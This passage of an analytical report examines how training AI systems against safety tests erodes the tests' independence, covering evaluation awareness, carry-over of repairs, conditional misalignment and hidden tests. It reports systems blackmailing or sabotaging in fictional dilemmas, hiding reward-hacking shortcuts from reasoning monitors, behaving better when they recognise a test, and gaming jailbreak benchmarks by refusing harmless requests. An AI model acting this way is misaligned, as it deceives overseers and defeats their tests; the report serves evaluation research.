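Fresh data can make up for an analyst's 150 abandoned equations because collecting the data does not change what is being studied. An ecologist can refit her model of a lake's algae many times without affecting the lake. A developer, however, can train an AI system until it passes a test, so results that had no influence on the analyst's fit may still depend on how the developer trained the system.

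This matters because people usually take the rate of deception in a test as a guide to deception in ordinary work. That is reasonable only if the system treats test situations much like any others. Training can make the test rate a poor guide in at least four ways.

### Four routes from the test into the system

Held-out data lose their independence most directly when the developer trains the system on cases that resemble the test. For example, a developer finds that a system blackmails an engineer in a fictional dilemma, writes thousands of similar dilemmas, and trains the system on responses in which the assistant behaves well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with tens of thousands of scenarios, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The scenarios need not copy any test item, so a search for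 overlapping text could find nothing. The system may learn not to harm people to get its way, or it may learn only to ignore emails in a scenario that offer leverage over someone, and it would get the same score either way.

A developer can also leave the test out of training and use it to choose among finished systems. The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10% of training runs produce an aligned system, meaning one that has the aims its developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned systems pass, so a developer who discards failures until one passes has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned system. If the developer instead trains systems to pass the test, and a tiny change is enough to make any misaligned system pass, all 1,000 pass and the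 chance is probably still about 10%.

Using the test only to choose which systems to release is therefore much safer than training on it, at least in this example. But it still makes the analyst's held-out data uninformative, because every released system has passed. A behaviour model that always predicts a pass is always right, even though half of the released systems are misaligned.

The 50% figure is also fragile. According to the post, real developers use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, which moves them some way towards training on the test. One commenter objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of runs produce aligned systems and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, but a developer who keeps going until something passes has only a 35% chance of an aligned system, because in the second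 case a misaligned one eventually passes. The developer would discard about three systems on average in the first case and nine in the second, so the number of discarded runs is evidence of which case holds.

Descriptions of the test can get into the training text without anyone planning it. Researchers publish a scenario, journalists write about it, and the developer trains the next system on the articles. The system can then learn what the scenario looks like, which actions count as failures and what earlier AI systems did, even if it never sees a test item. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using systems that Anthropic had pretrained (trained on general text) before it published the test. They also found that training on documents alone, in this case texts about Anthropic's principles and stories of well-behaved AI, cut one blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. An article about an AI that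 resorts to blackmail might teach a system to avoid blackmail, or it might teach the system that this is how AI systems act in such stories.

Finally, training can make tests recognisable. A system that can distinguish a test from real use may behave well in one and badly in the other, even if nobody trained it on the test or chose it for its score. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 shows how hard it is to find which training is responsible. Anthropic had removed parts of its earlier training that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness, and it trained Opus 4.5 on no cases resembling its blackmail test. An early version mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did, but by the end of training Opus 4.5 mentioned it about as often. Anthropic partly explains this by the fact that it had also trained the system to think about why a user might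 be asking for something, since one possible reason is that the user is running a test. Thinking about a user's motives is also useful in real conversations, so a developer would be reluctant to remove that training.

Some of this ability comes from general text, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found traces of it in two systems before any fine-tuning and stronger ones afterwards. Recognising a test undermines it only if the system then behaves differently. In June 2026, Anthropic reported only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour. Later evidence is less reassuring, though thin. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on one task, in which Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a behaviour benchmark. *Anthropic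 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company barely estimates the size of the effect in its report on the related Claude Mythos 5.2.

### What each kind of split can block

An analyst splits the data after the developer has finished training. The results on both sides of the split come from systems that the developer has already fitted, so no division of those results can undo the fit. The three usual precautions therefore do much less here than they do against an analyst's own overfitting:

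| Route | Random split | Blocked split | Secret test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on test-like cases | No protection | Works only if the developer also kept the held-out group, and cases like it, out of training | Keeps the actual items out of training, but not imitations of a known format |
| Choosing among runs by test score | No protection | Works only if scores on the held-out group had no influence on the choice | Works if the developer never learns the scores |
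| Descriptions in the training text | No protection | A split by date can separate systems trained before publication from later ones | Works while nobody publishes a description |
| Recognisable tests | No protection | No protection if every group consists of tests | No protection if the new tests look as artificial as the old ones |

For example, an analyst might hold out every scenario about a missing file to test whether the behaviour model can predict results for an unfamiliar template. But if the developer trained the system on both missing files and lost parcels, the template is unfamiliar to the analyst but not to the system.

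Secrecy does the most to keep a test independent, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing what the test rewards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which private tests brought scores closer to user satisfaction on ten of 13 benchmarks and moved them further from it on three. On those three, the hidden version gave more credit for abilities in which developers had already invested heavily.

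### How much of the improvement carries over

A simple formula separates what a test can measure from what it cannot. Let p be the rate of misbehaviour before training, and assume that it is the same on the test as elsewhere. Training removes a fraction a of the misbehaviour on the test. A share g of that improvement, the carry-over, also appears in situations unlike the test. The rates after training are then:

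on the test: p(1 − a)

elsewhere: p(1 − ag)

For example, Kutasov and colleagues report a rate of 22% before test-like training and about 1% after the largest version of it, so *a* is about 21/22, or 0.95.

| Carry-over (g) | Rate on the test | Rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 11.5% |
| 0 | 1% | 22% |

The expression for the test rate does not contain g, so adding items from the same test doesn't help estimate g. The standard error of a 1% rate is about 0.6 percentage points with 300 independent items and about 0.06 with 30,000. But even with the larger test and g limited to between 0 and 1, the rate elsewhere could be anything from 1% to 22%.

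Comparisons between systems can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a second developer has never trained on such cases, and its system misbehaves 5% of the time both on the test and elsewhere. The first system misbehaves one-fifth as often on the test, but if its carry-over is 0.5, it misbehaves more than twice as often as the second system everywhere else.

To estimate g, someone has to measure the rate elsewhere before and after training. If these rates are q₀ and q₁, then:

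g = (1 − q₁/q₀) / a

A fall from 22% to 16.5% elsewhere would give a carry-over of about 0.26. This version doesn't require equal starting rates, but it does require a decision about what "elsewhere" means, because g can differ between situations and is negative wherever training makes conduct worse. The carry-over can also depend on small details of the prompt. In an experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the rate of misbehaviour was zero on standard questions but 11.6% when the prompt resembled the training cases.

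When a developer chooses among finished runs, carry-over depends on how closely the runs' test rates track their rates elsewhere. If the two rates vary by the same amount from run to run and have a roughly linear relationship, g is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, picking a run whose test rate is 10 points below average lowers the expected rate elsewhere by 5 points.

Evaluation awareness can produce the figures in the bottom row of the table without any repair. A system that misbehaves 22% of the time, but never when it recognises a test, will misbehave on 1.1% of the test items if it recognises 95% of them.

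### Performative prediction and the Lucas critique

Researchers in other fields have dealt with measurements and forecasts that change what they measure or predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. One of their examples is a bank that expects a customer to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely.

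Machine learning theory usually assumes that a model is judged on data from a fixed source D. In their work, Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the data that result when people act on a model with parameters θ, so the model helps determine the data used to judge it. They define the model's performative risk as its average error on these data.

They illustrate this with a biased coin, but the arithmetic also works for the bank. Suppose a group of customers would default 70% of the time at the standard interest rate. The bank raises the interest rate enough to add 2 points to the default rate for every 10 points by which its forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% leads to a default rate of 74%. If the bank refits its forecast to 74%, the default rate rises to 74.8%, and further refitting settles at 75%, where forecast and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative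 stability. Held-out loans from that year would confirm the forecast, but they would not show that the higher interest rate caused 5 points of the default rate.

A forecast can even score better by changing the outcomes it predicts. A forecast of 83% would lead to a default rate of about 77%, an error of more than 6 points. Yet its expected Brier score would be 0.183, slightly better than the stable forecast's 0.188, because more defaults make the outcomes easier to predict. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), distinguishes between learning a pattern and steering people towards an outcome, and here the better score comes from steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) likewise describes predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

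An analyst's forecast about AI can be performative in this sense. If a regulator delays a release because an analyst predicts a high rate of deception, the developer will probably train the system to deceive less, and the forecast will look wrong. But developers also train against tests that nobody has published a forecast for. In those cases the data depend on the choice of test, so D(test) would be better notation than D(θ).

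The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, raised a similar problem about government policy. Economists had fitted equations to records in which faster inflation went with higher output, and some concluded that permanently higher inflation would permanently raise output. Lucas offered a different explanation. A seller who sees the price of her goods rise cannot immediately tell whether customers want more of them or all prices are rising. When inflation is higher than expected, sellers mistake part of it for extra demand and produce more. In simplified form:

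output = normal output + c × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose c is 0.5, output is measured in per cent of its normal level, and sellers expect inflation of 2%. A year of 5% inflation then raises output by 1.5%. If the government keeps inflation at 5%, sellers come to expect it and the gain disappears. An economist could have fitted the old relationship, tested it on held-out years under the old policy, and found it accurate. Lucas concluded that economists cannot validly use such models to compare policies, "regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period" or in short-term forecasting.

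A behaviour model that uses test scores to predict rates elsewhere can become unreliable when developers start training for the test. Suppose an analyst fits such a model to systems whose developers ignored the test, and finds that a one-point difference in test score corresponds to a one-point difference in the rate elsewhere. Once regulators use the test to decide on releases, developers have a reason to train on similar cases, and the old relationship may no longer hold. Held-out systems from the earlier period cannot reveal the change. Lucas thought economists could still forecast the effects of well-understood policy rules if past data showed how people's behaviour varied with the rule. Similarly, a behaviour model could include the developer's training policy among its inputs.

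The comparison is inexact in one respect, since Lucas's sellers act differently because their expectations have changed, while a developer changes the AI system directly. Evaluation awareness is the closest match, because the system responds to whether it takes itself to be under evaluation.

### A fishery managed by the model under test

Ecologists also model systems that people manage, so the contrast with the lake is too simple. In an invented fishery, a model estimates that the stock can yield 20,000 tonnes a year without shrinking. The fisheries agency makes this the legal catch limit, and the boats catch all of it. An ecologist who held out that year's landings would find that the model had predicted them almost perfectly. But if the stock can sustain only 12,000 tonnes, it has shrunk by 8,000 tonnes in the same year. The landings were not used to fit the model, but the model determined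 them through the catch limit.

So ecologists can lose the independence of their held-out data too. But a fishery agency can have a research vessel sample the fish directly, and AI developers often have no equivalent. The agency has no way to raise the vessel's catch while the stock declines, because changing the catch limit affects the survey result only by changing the number of fish. Heavy fishing may eventually alter the fish themselves, by favouring those that breed young, but it doesn't make them gather where the survey takes place.

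A developer adjusts billions of parameters, and some adjustments improve the AI system's behaviour on the test much more than its behaviour elsewhere. The held-out data's independence depends on whether the manager can change the measurement without changing what it is supposed to measure. By that standard, the warden who released and culled hares to match a target count is in the same position as the developer.

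### The reply that training is meant to change behaviour

Developers can reasonably answer much of this by saying that training is meant to change behaviour. If they discover that a system blackmails people, they should fix the fault even if the test is then less independent. A garage can legitimately replace worn brakes after a failed inspection, and the second inspection is still informative because brakes that stop a car at the inspection centre also stop it on the road. In the formula, this repair has a carry-over close to 1.

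Some repairs to AI systems are probably like this. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on the relevant cases when the problem is narrow, such as one specific trick for getting around a system's safeguards. If the test covers nearly every form of the trick, few cases remain untested. But they saw the behaviour in the blackmail scenarios as a symptom of a much broader failure, and training on those scenarios can remove the symptom without repairing that failure.

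A developer can also try to raise carry-over by training on a wider range of situations. *Broadening the training set for alignment* explains this with a network that learns to recognise forks. Recognising a familiar fork from a new angle is an easy test. Recognising a new fork of similar design is slightly harder, and the post places most current AI tests about this far from the training data. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further away. The post suggests training on more kinds of decision, including whether to escape human control, and varying the circumstances in which each arises.

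This advice is sensible, but it makes carry-over harder to measure, because each situation added to training leaves one fewer for checking the result. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to the post on choosing among runs, accepts that it is better to train on some measures and reserve others. It adds that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment.

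The reply refutes the view that a system must be suspect if it passes after a repair. It does not make the old test informative again, because the result would be 1% whether the repair carried over to situations outside the test completely or not at all. A developer who says that the repair carries over is predicting what will happen in those situations, and can write the prediction down and have it scored like any other.

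## What experiments show about training on cases that resemble the test

Kutasov and colleagues tested the AI system on the fictional dilemmas that their training cases imitated, and also ran an automated audit of its general conduct, which those cases did not imitate. They could therefore check whether their repair carried over beyond the dilemmas. They then tried training data that looked nothing like the dilemmas, so their results also give some idea of how much the resemblance matters.

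### Anthropic's repair of the blackmail problem

The dilemmas gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Averaged over the three, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Further training brought the rate down by very different amounts:

| Further training | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
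| Test-like scenarios in which it also reasons well about why | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The 15% surprised Kutasov and colleagues because each of the roughly 10,000 training transcripts showed an assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test. To get better responses, they had Claude write a new set with extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the new one it spent more effort working through its ethical obligations. Training on the new set lowered the rate to 3%.

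In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma. In one, a person who protects a power grid from hackers asks how much of the network a program should be able to disrupt without waiting for staff approval. The assistant declines to name a figure because the people responsible for the grid should decide, and it suggests ways to speed up approval. These are ordinary chats, whereas in the test dilemmas the system acts on its own and uses tools. Yet training on the advice conversations matched the best result from training on test-like cases, with about one twenty-eighth as much data.

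Test-like training nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the dilemmas but did not reduce it in the audit. The system trained on advice had the best overall result. Both systems misbehaved on 1% of the dilemmas, so a behaviour model that predicts audit results from the dilemmas alone would predict the same result for both and be wrong about at least one.

The advice resembled the test less than the other training data did, but the two sets also differed in how Claude wrote the responses. Claude had rewritten every piece of advice to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should think and act. The test-like responses came from extra instructions and filtering, without this rewriting. When Kutasov and colleagues left the rewriting out of the advice data, the rate on the dilemmas was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. Leaving out a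 similar revision of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, which could be chance. Some of the advice's advantage on the audit may therefore come from better responses and not from the change of situation.

The dilemmas were not an independent test of the advice data either. The process for generating the advice started from a summary of the behaviour that worried Anthropic, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The team also compared many versions of the data on the dilemmas. Luck in choosing among versions cannot explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but the audit is still the better evidence.

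Anthropic's released systems show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods, scored 0% on the same family of tests. In situations far from the training cases, however, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 systems. This could be because training on test-like scenarios carries over poorly to other situations, but it could also be because Anthropic changed its other training data, its training tasks and its rewards between these releases.

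### Agents that tune to several tests at once

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a system's safeguards). For each failure, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method to correct it in a small open AI system. Each attempt trained the system for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result.

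Chen and colleagues divided their safety tests into three groups:

1. **Three to five benchmarks for tuning.** The agents learned their system's score on these after every attempt, but never saw the test items.
2. **One hidden benchmark.** The agents did not know it existed. When they had finished, the researchers took the three leading methods and kept the one with the highest score on it.
3. **An audit with a program called Petri.** One AI system invents situations and converses with the system under test, and a judge grades the worst conduct from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Nobody chose a method by its audit result.

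The hidden benchmark was held-out data until the researchers used it to pick a winner, which made it a selection set. The winner's score on it then included some luck, but only two or three percentage points according to the selection calculation for the best of three methods on about 200 items. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their claim about the hidden benchmark by reporting the method that ranked first on the tuning benchmarks. That method beat the untrained system on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. On the audit, the chosen methods improved on the untrained systems for almost every failure and conversation length.

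Chen and colleagues call the hidden benchmark a "validation set" for choosing a method, as is normal in machine learning. In ecologists' terms, choosing a method is part of calibration, and only the audit counts as validation.

The agents' score rewarded methods that improved every tuning benchmark. For each benchmark, the scoring program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained system and a perfect score the method had closed:

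gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

It then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 50% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 50%. One that closes 90% on two of them and 1% on the third scores 20%, although its ordinary average is 60%. A method that leaves any benchmark no better than before scores zero.

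To find out whether the number of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with agents that tuned to only one. They did this for prompt injection, where a system obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, and on a larger scale for jailbreaks:

| Benchmark used for tuning | Gap closed on that benchmark | Result on other benchmarks for the same failure |
|---|---|---|
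| Open Prompt Injection | 70.9% | Gaps closed of −11.9% and 2.0% |
| HarmBench (jailbreaks) | 69.3% | Average score within 0.03 of the untrained system's |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreaks) | 24.2% | Average score within 0.03 of the untrained system's |
| StrongREJECT (jailbreaks) | 79.2% | Average score within 0.03 of the untrained system's |

For jailbreaks, the middle column gives the best method of the median agent, and the last column concerns each team's winning method. The three jailbreak teams trained and scored 453 methods, so lack of effort does not explain the failure. A system can also do well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing nearly everything. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the system refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, those methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted.

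### Whether variety explains the difference

Variety in the tuning data is the obvious explanation for why only one of the repairs carried over. Kutasov and colleagues trained on many scenarios, but all of them posed the same kind of dilemma. Chen's agents had to improve results on several tests that differed in source and form. In the jailbreak tests, for example, the harmful request might be reworded, placed inside a role-play or accompanied by an odd string of characters. A smaller experiment by Kutasov and colleagues also supports this explanation. They kept the users' requests from ordinary safety-training chats but added descriptions of tools the system never needed and more varied instructions. The system then improved faster on the dilemmas.

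The two studies differ in more than variety, because Chen and colleagues prohibited what Kutasov and colleagues were testing. A monitoring program checked each method before training and was supposed to reject any data that imitated a benchmark. Chen and colleagues classed 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, and ten of those involved training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the ten reached the top three. The benchmarks therefore influenced the repaired systems mainly through the choice of methods, which ought to be safer than training on imitations of the test. But the prohibition wasn't enough by itself, because the agents with only one benchmark also worked under it, and their methods still failed on other benchmarks.

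The studies also differ in how far from the training cases they looked for improvement. Chen and colleagues required the hidden benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the tuning benchmarks. They treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for instance, as separate mechanisms, and did not expect repairing one to fix the other. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was a set of unseen games from one of the tuning benchmarks. Their audit also looked for the same failure in new situations. Kutasov's audit, by contrast, covered many kinds of misconduct. Both results could therefore be true of the same repair, if training against blackmail carried over to other forms of coercion but no further.

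Chen's agents worked on open systems with two to seven billion parameters and could change the training method as well as the data. In a side experiment on sycophancy, agents that could only train the system to imitate example answers closed at most 6.0% of the gap, compared with 26.4% for agents that could choose any method. This experiment measured success only on the tuning benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about whether the improvements carry over to other tests. Most of Kutasov's experiments used imitation, although the team reports similar effects from reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and the developer rewards the good attempts.

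Variety probably accounts for a good part of the difference, since it was the main thing Chen and colleagues changed in the runs with one benchmark. It is hard to say how much, because the two studies measured carry-over at such different distances from the training cases. It would be more informative to train one AI system on imitations of one test, then three, then five, and run the same broad audit each time.

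Variety also has limits. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the agents' ranking:

| Method's position in the ranking | Audit score for deception | Audit score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained system | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One-tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower scores are safer. Moving from the middle to the top of the ranking made little or no difference to the audit result, so a behaviour model fitted to the lower half would predict too much improvement for the best methods. The lowest-ranked method for deception improved every tuning benchmark at least slightly but made the audit result worse. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to distinguish a true plateau from slow progress. The systems may have had nothing more to learn from the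 benchmarks, or, being so small, they may already have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

The training probably had side effects too. The agents' methods had to pass a check on general ability, which included a test of following precise instructions. Scores on that test fell for all ten repaired systems, by up to 12 points. Every method still passed because each fall was within the margin of error. But if training had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand.

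Petri was an independent test only while nobody used it to tune a model. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, using a Petri audit of all ten failures as the score. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best version scored 65%, close to the 72% of the released Opus 4.8, with only about 2,400 training examples. This is an impressive search result, but it is much weaker evidence about conduct elsewhere than the audits of the small systems, because Sonnet had used that score to choose the training data.

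### Misbehaviour that survives in particular contexts

Even a broad audit can miss misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* studies emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a system behave badly in general. A system trained to write insecure code may give dangerous medical advice or praise Nazis. The paper tests whether several remedies proposed by developers remove the bad behaviour or only confine it to certain contexts.

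One remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained poison, and all the poisoned recipes were for fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat, its rate of misaligned answers was below 0.4% on the standard questions but 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a format used in Python programming. An analyst who held out some of the standard questions would have predicted the results on them well but learned nothing about the Python format.

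A second remedy more closely resembles a developer's repair. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard questions. The rate was ten times as high in the programming format, which the paper presents as misalignment hidden by the repair, but it was still only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers in 2,400. A system trained on 90% insecure code, without the later chat training, had a rate of 25.0% in the same format. The chat training therefore seems to have removed nearly all the misbehaviour in both contexts, which is a high carry-over.

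According to *Conditional misalignment*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave chat-based safety training to systems that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Misbehaviour disappeared from tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the system acted on its own. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original blackmail problem to much the same gap between training and testing. Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 systems consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, but the dilemmas required tool use.

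An analyst may have trouble guessing which contexts to hold out. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples that hinted at Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction, the trained systems seldom identified themselves as Hitler. Some did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction with the opposite meaning but mostly the same words. The results varied a lot between training runs, and in all these experiments the researchers deliberately included the bad examples in the training data. The experiments show that tests can miss misbehaviour in this way, but not how often this happens in released systems.

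### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. This gives them a second measurement besides the system's actions, but training can make it unreliable too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production system, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well on a task without properly doing it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

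- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions.
- The share of shortcuts that the system took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% is a fall in vocabulary, although summaries of the accident often describe it as a fall in openly discussed shortcuts. The number of shortcuts the system admitted to probably fell much less. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that their number grew in line with the features in its solutions, to 126. It would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of only 10%, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

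Google also did a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although it comes from one small run of each kind.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning). It argues that these accidents mislead outsiders, because a system that misbehaves deliberately may write reasoning that makes its behaviour look like an honest mistake. Later systems could partly inherit the habit of writing such reasoning if developers begin their training with reasoning written by earlier systems. Redwood Research accepts that Anthropic relied little on written reasoning for the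 claims in its risk report, which limits the damage to those claims.

### Evaluation awareness

Written reasoning is also one of the main ways to find out whether a system has recognised a test. In their experiments on larger systems, Chen and colleagues added a check for this, in which the audit's judge rated each conversation from 1 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 10 (the system said without prompting that it was being tested and explained how it knew). They rejected any training method that significantly raised the average rating. The two open systems they started from averaged 1.000 and 1.002, so these systems hardly ever mentioned being tested.

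This check detects that a system has recognised a test only if the system reveals it. A training method could therefore pass by making the system worse at recognising tests or by making it less likely to say when it does. The second case would be a small version of Google's accident. The risk is lower here because Chen and colleagues used the rating to discard methods and did not train the systems on it directly.

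Leaving out the conversations in which a system mentions being tested is a common correction, but it also misses the tests that the system recognises without saying so. Suppose a system misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not recognise a test and 2% of the time when it does. It recognises 75% of tests but mentions this in only 30% of all tests. The measured rate of misbehaviour is 4%. Leaving out the 30% raises it to 4.9%, less than half the 10% rate in situations that the system does not take for tests. The analyst cannot correct for the remaining difference without knowing how often the system recognised a test and said nothing.

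Knowing about a test does not necessarily make a system behave better. When Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in one of the dilemmas a name other than Claude, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more. They suspect that the system treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as AIs in stories often do. If they are right, a test that looks like fiction can overstate misbehaviour, while one that looks like an examination understates it. The quick experiment on Claude Fable 5.2's cheating found such an understatement, but in that experiment the system was told about the test. A system that only suspects a test may react less, and Anthropic estimated that the effects on Claude Sonnet 5 were modest.

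How a system behaves outside tests also depends on why it behaves well in them. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a podcast episode with Bronson Schoen of the safety organisation Apollo Research, discusses two possibilities. A system may only seek a good grade, or it may have a long-term aim and behave well because misbehaving in a test would hinder that aim. Both kinds of system could act identically in every test. Schoen thinks today's systems mostly seek rewards and good grades, but he expects this ambiguity to become the central problem as developers train systems on much longer tasks.

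## Keeping a test out of the developer's training process

An AI system that seeks only good grades can behave perfectly on every test its developer trains against. To learn how it behaves otherwise, someone has to keep a test independent of the training process. That means not training on similar cases, not choosing among training runs by their scores on the test, keeping descriptions of the test out of the training text, and removing signs that let the system recognise a test. No available remedy does all four.

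### Tests held by an outside body

An outside body can write the scenarios, run them on the developer's system and report the result without showing the developer any of the scenarios. This keeps them out of training. It also prevents the developer from using the scores to choose among training runs, if the outside body tests only the version the developer has already decided to release.

The scenarios are most exposed during the test itself. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that one side has always had to take a risk. Either the developer hands over its valuable system, or the tester sends its prompts to the developer's computers, revealing the test to the developer. Developers have promised not to log such prompts, but the tester has to trust them to keep that promise.

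In August 2026 Google announced a trial of a technical solution, described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The test runs in an enclave, a sealed computing environment whose contents neither side can read. The auditing organisation AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that makes benchmarks, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own. Neither organisation could see the internal parameters of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried the software in 2024, but only with an old public system and public biology questions, so neither side risked revealing confidential material.

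The pilot solves a real problem, but it has limits. The enclave was on Google's own cloud, so the testers relied on cryptographic checks of hardware that Google runs. Flash-Lite is also a small system that had been available for some time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's safety documents, lists the Flash-Lite card as last updated in September 2025. The pilot therefore does not show that a developer would submit its strongest system this way before release. An enclave also hides the prompts only from people. The system still receives them, so it can detect an artificial scenario as easily as it would anywhere else. Finally, an enclave does not stop a developer from training on imitations of a format that the testers have described in public.

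### What hidden tests reward

Secrecy can also change what a test measures. In Dave and colleagues' simulated market, private tests narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The market has six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, funders, a regulator and news media, and it runs for 40 rounds of about a month each. In one version, AI systems make the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders, and in another, fixed rules do.

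Each developer's product has a strength in six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. A test score is a weighted sum of these strengths, apart from some random noise. Customers' satisfaction depends on the same strengths, weighted by what the customers need. In the simulation, making a test private changes its weights somewhat, so the score changes even if the product does not:

change in score = Σ (hidden weight − public weight) × strength

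Suppose a product has a strength of 0.8 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge. A public test of medical reasoning gives knowledge 65% of the weight and reasoning 35%, so the product scores 0.605. If the hidden version weights them equally, the score rises to 0.65. Customer satisfaction stays at 0.58, so the gap between score and satisfaction grows from 0.025 to 0.07. If the public test had instead given reasoning 65% of the weight, switching to equal weights would lower the score from 0.695 to 0.65 and narrow the gap.

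The developers are stronger in reasoning because the benchmarks together give it more weight (about 26%, compared with 16% for knowledge), so the developers invest more in it. Applying the hidden weights to the developers' final strengths gives the right direction of change for all 13 benchmarks, but applying them to the starting strengths gives the wrong direction for three. The result therefore depends partly on how developers respond to the tests. When the hidden tests kept the public weights and differed only in how the evaluator reported them, no stable pattern appeared.

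Dave and colleagues rightly call the simulation a "hypothesis generator rather than a predictor". They chose to represent secrecy as a change of weights and chose which abilities gained weight on each test. Counting only the customers who care most about safety would move four of the 13 benchmarks from one group to the other. The ten-to-three split therefore means little outside the simulation.

A hidden test could plausibly measure something different from the public version. For example, a hidden test of deception might happen to contain more scenarios that a system can pass by refusing to help, which would favour overcautious systems. An outside body can check for this by giving both versions to several systems too old to have trained on either. If the systems rank differently on the two versions, that would suggest the versions measure different things.

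### Development and assurance tests inside a company

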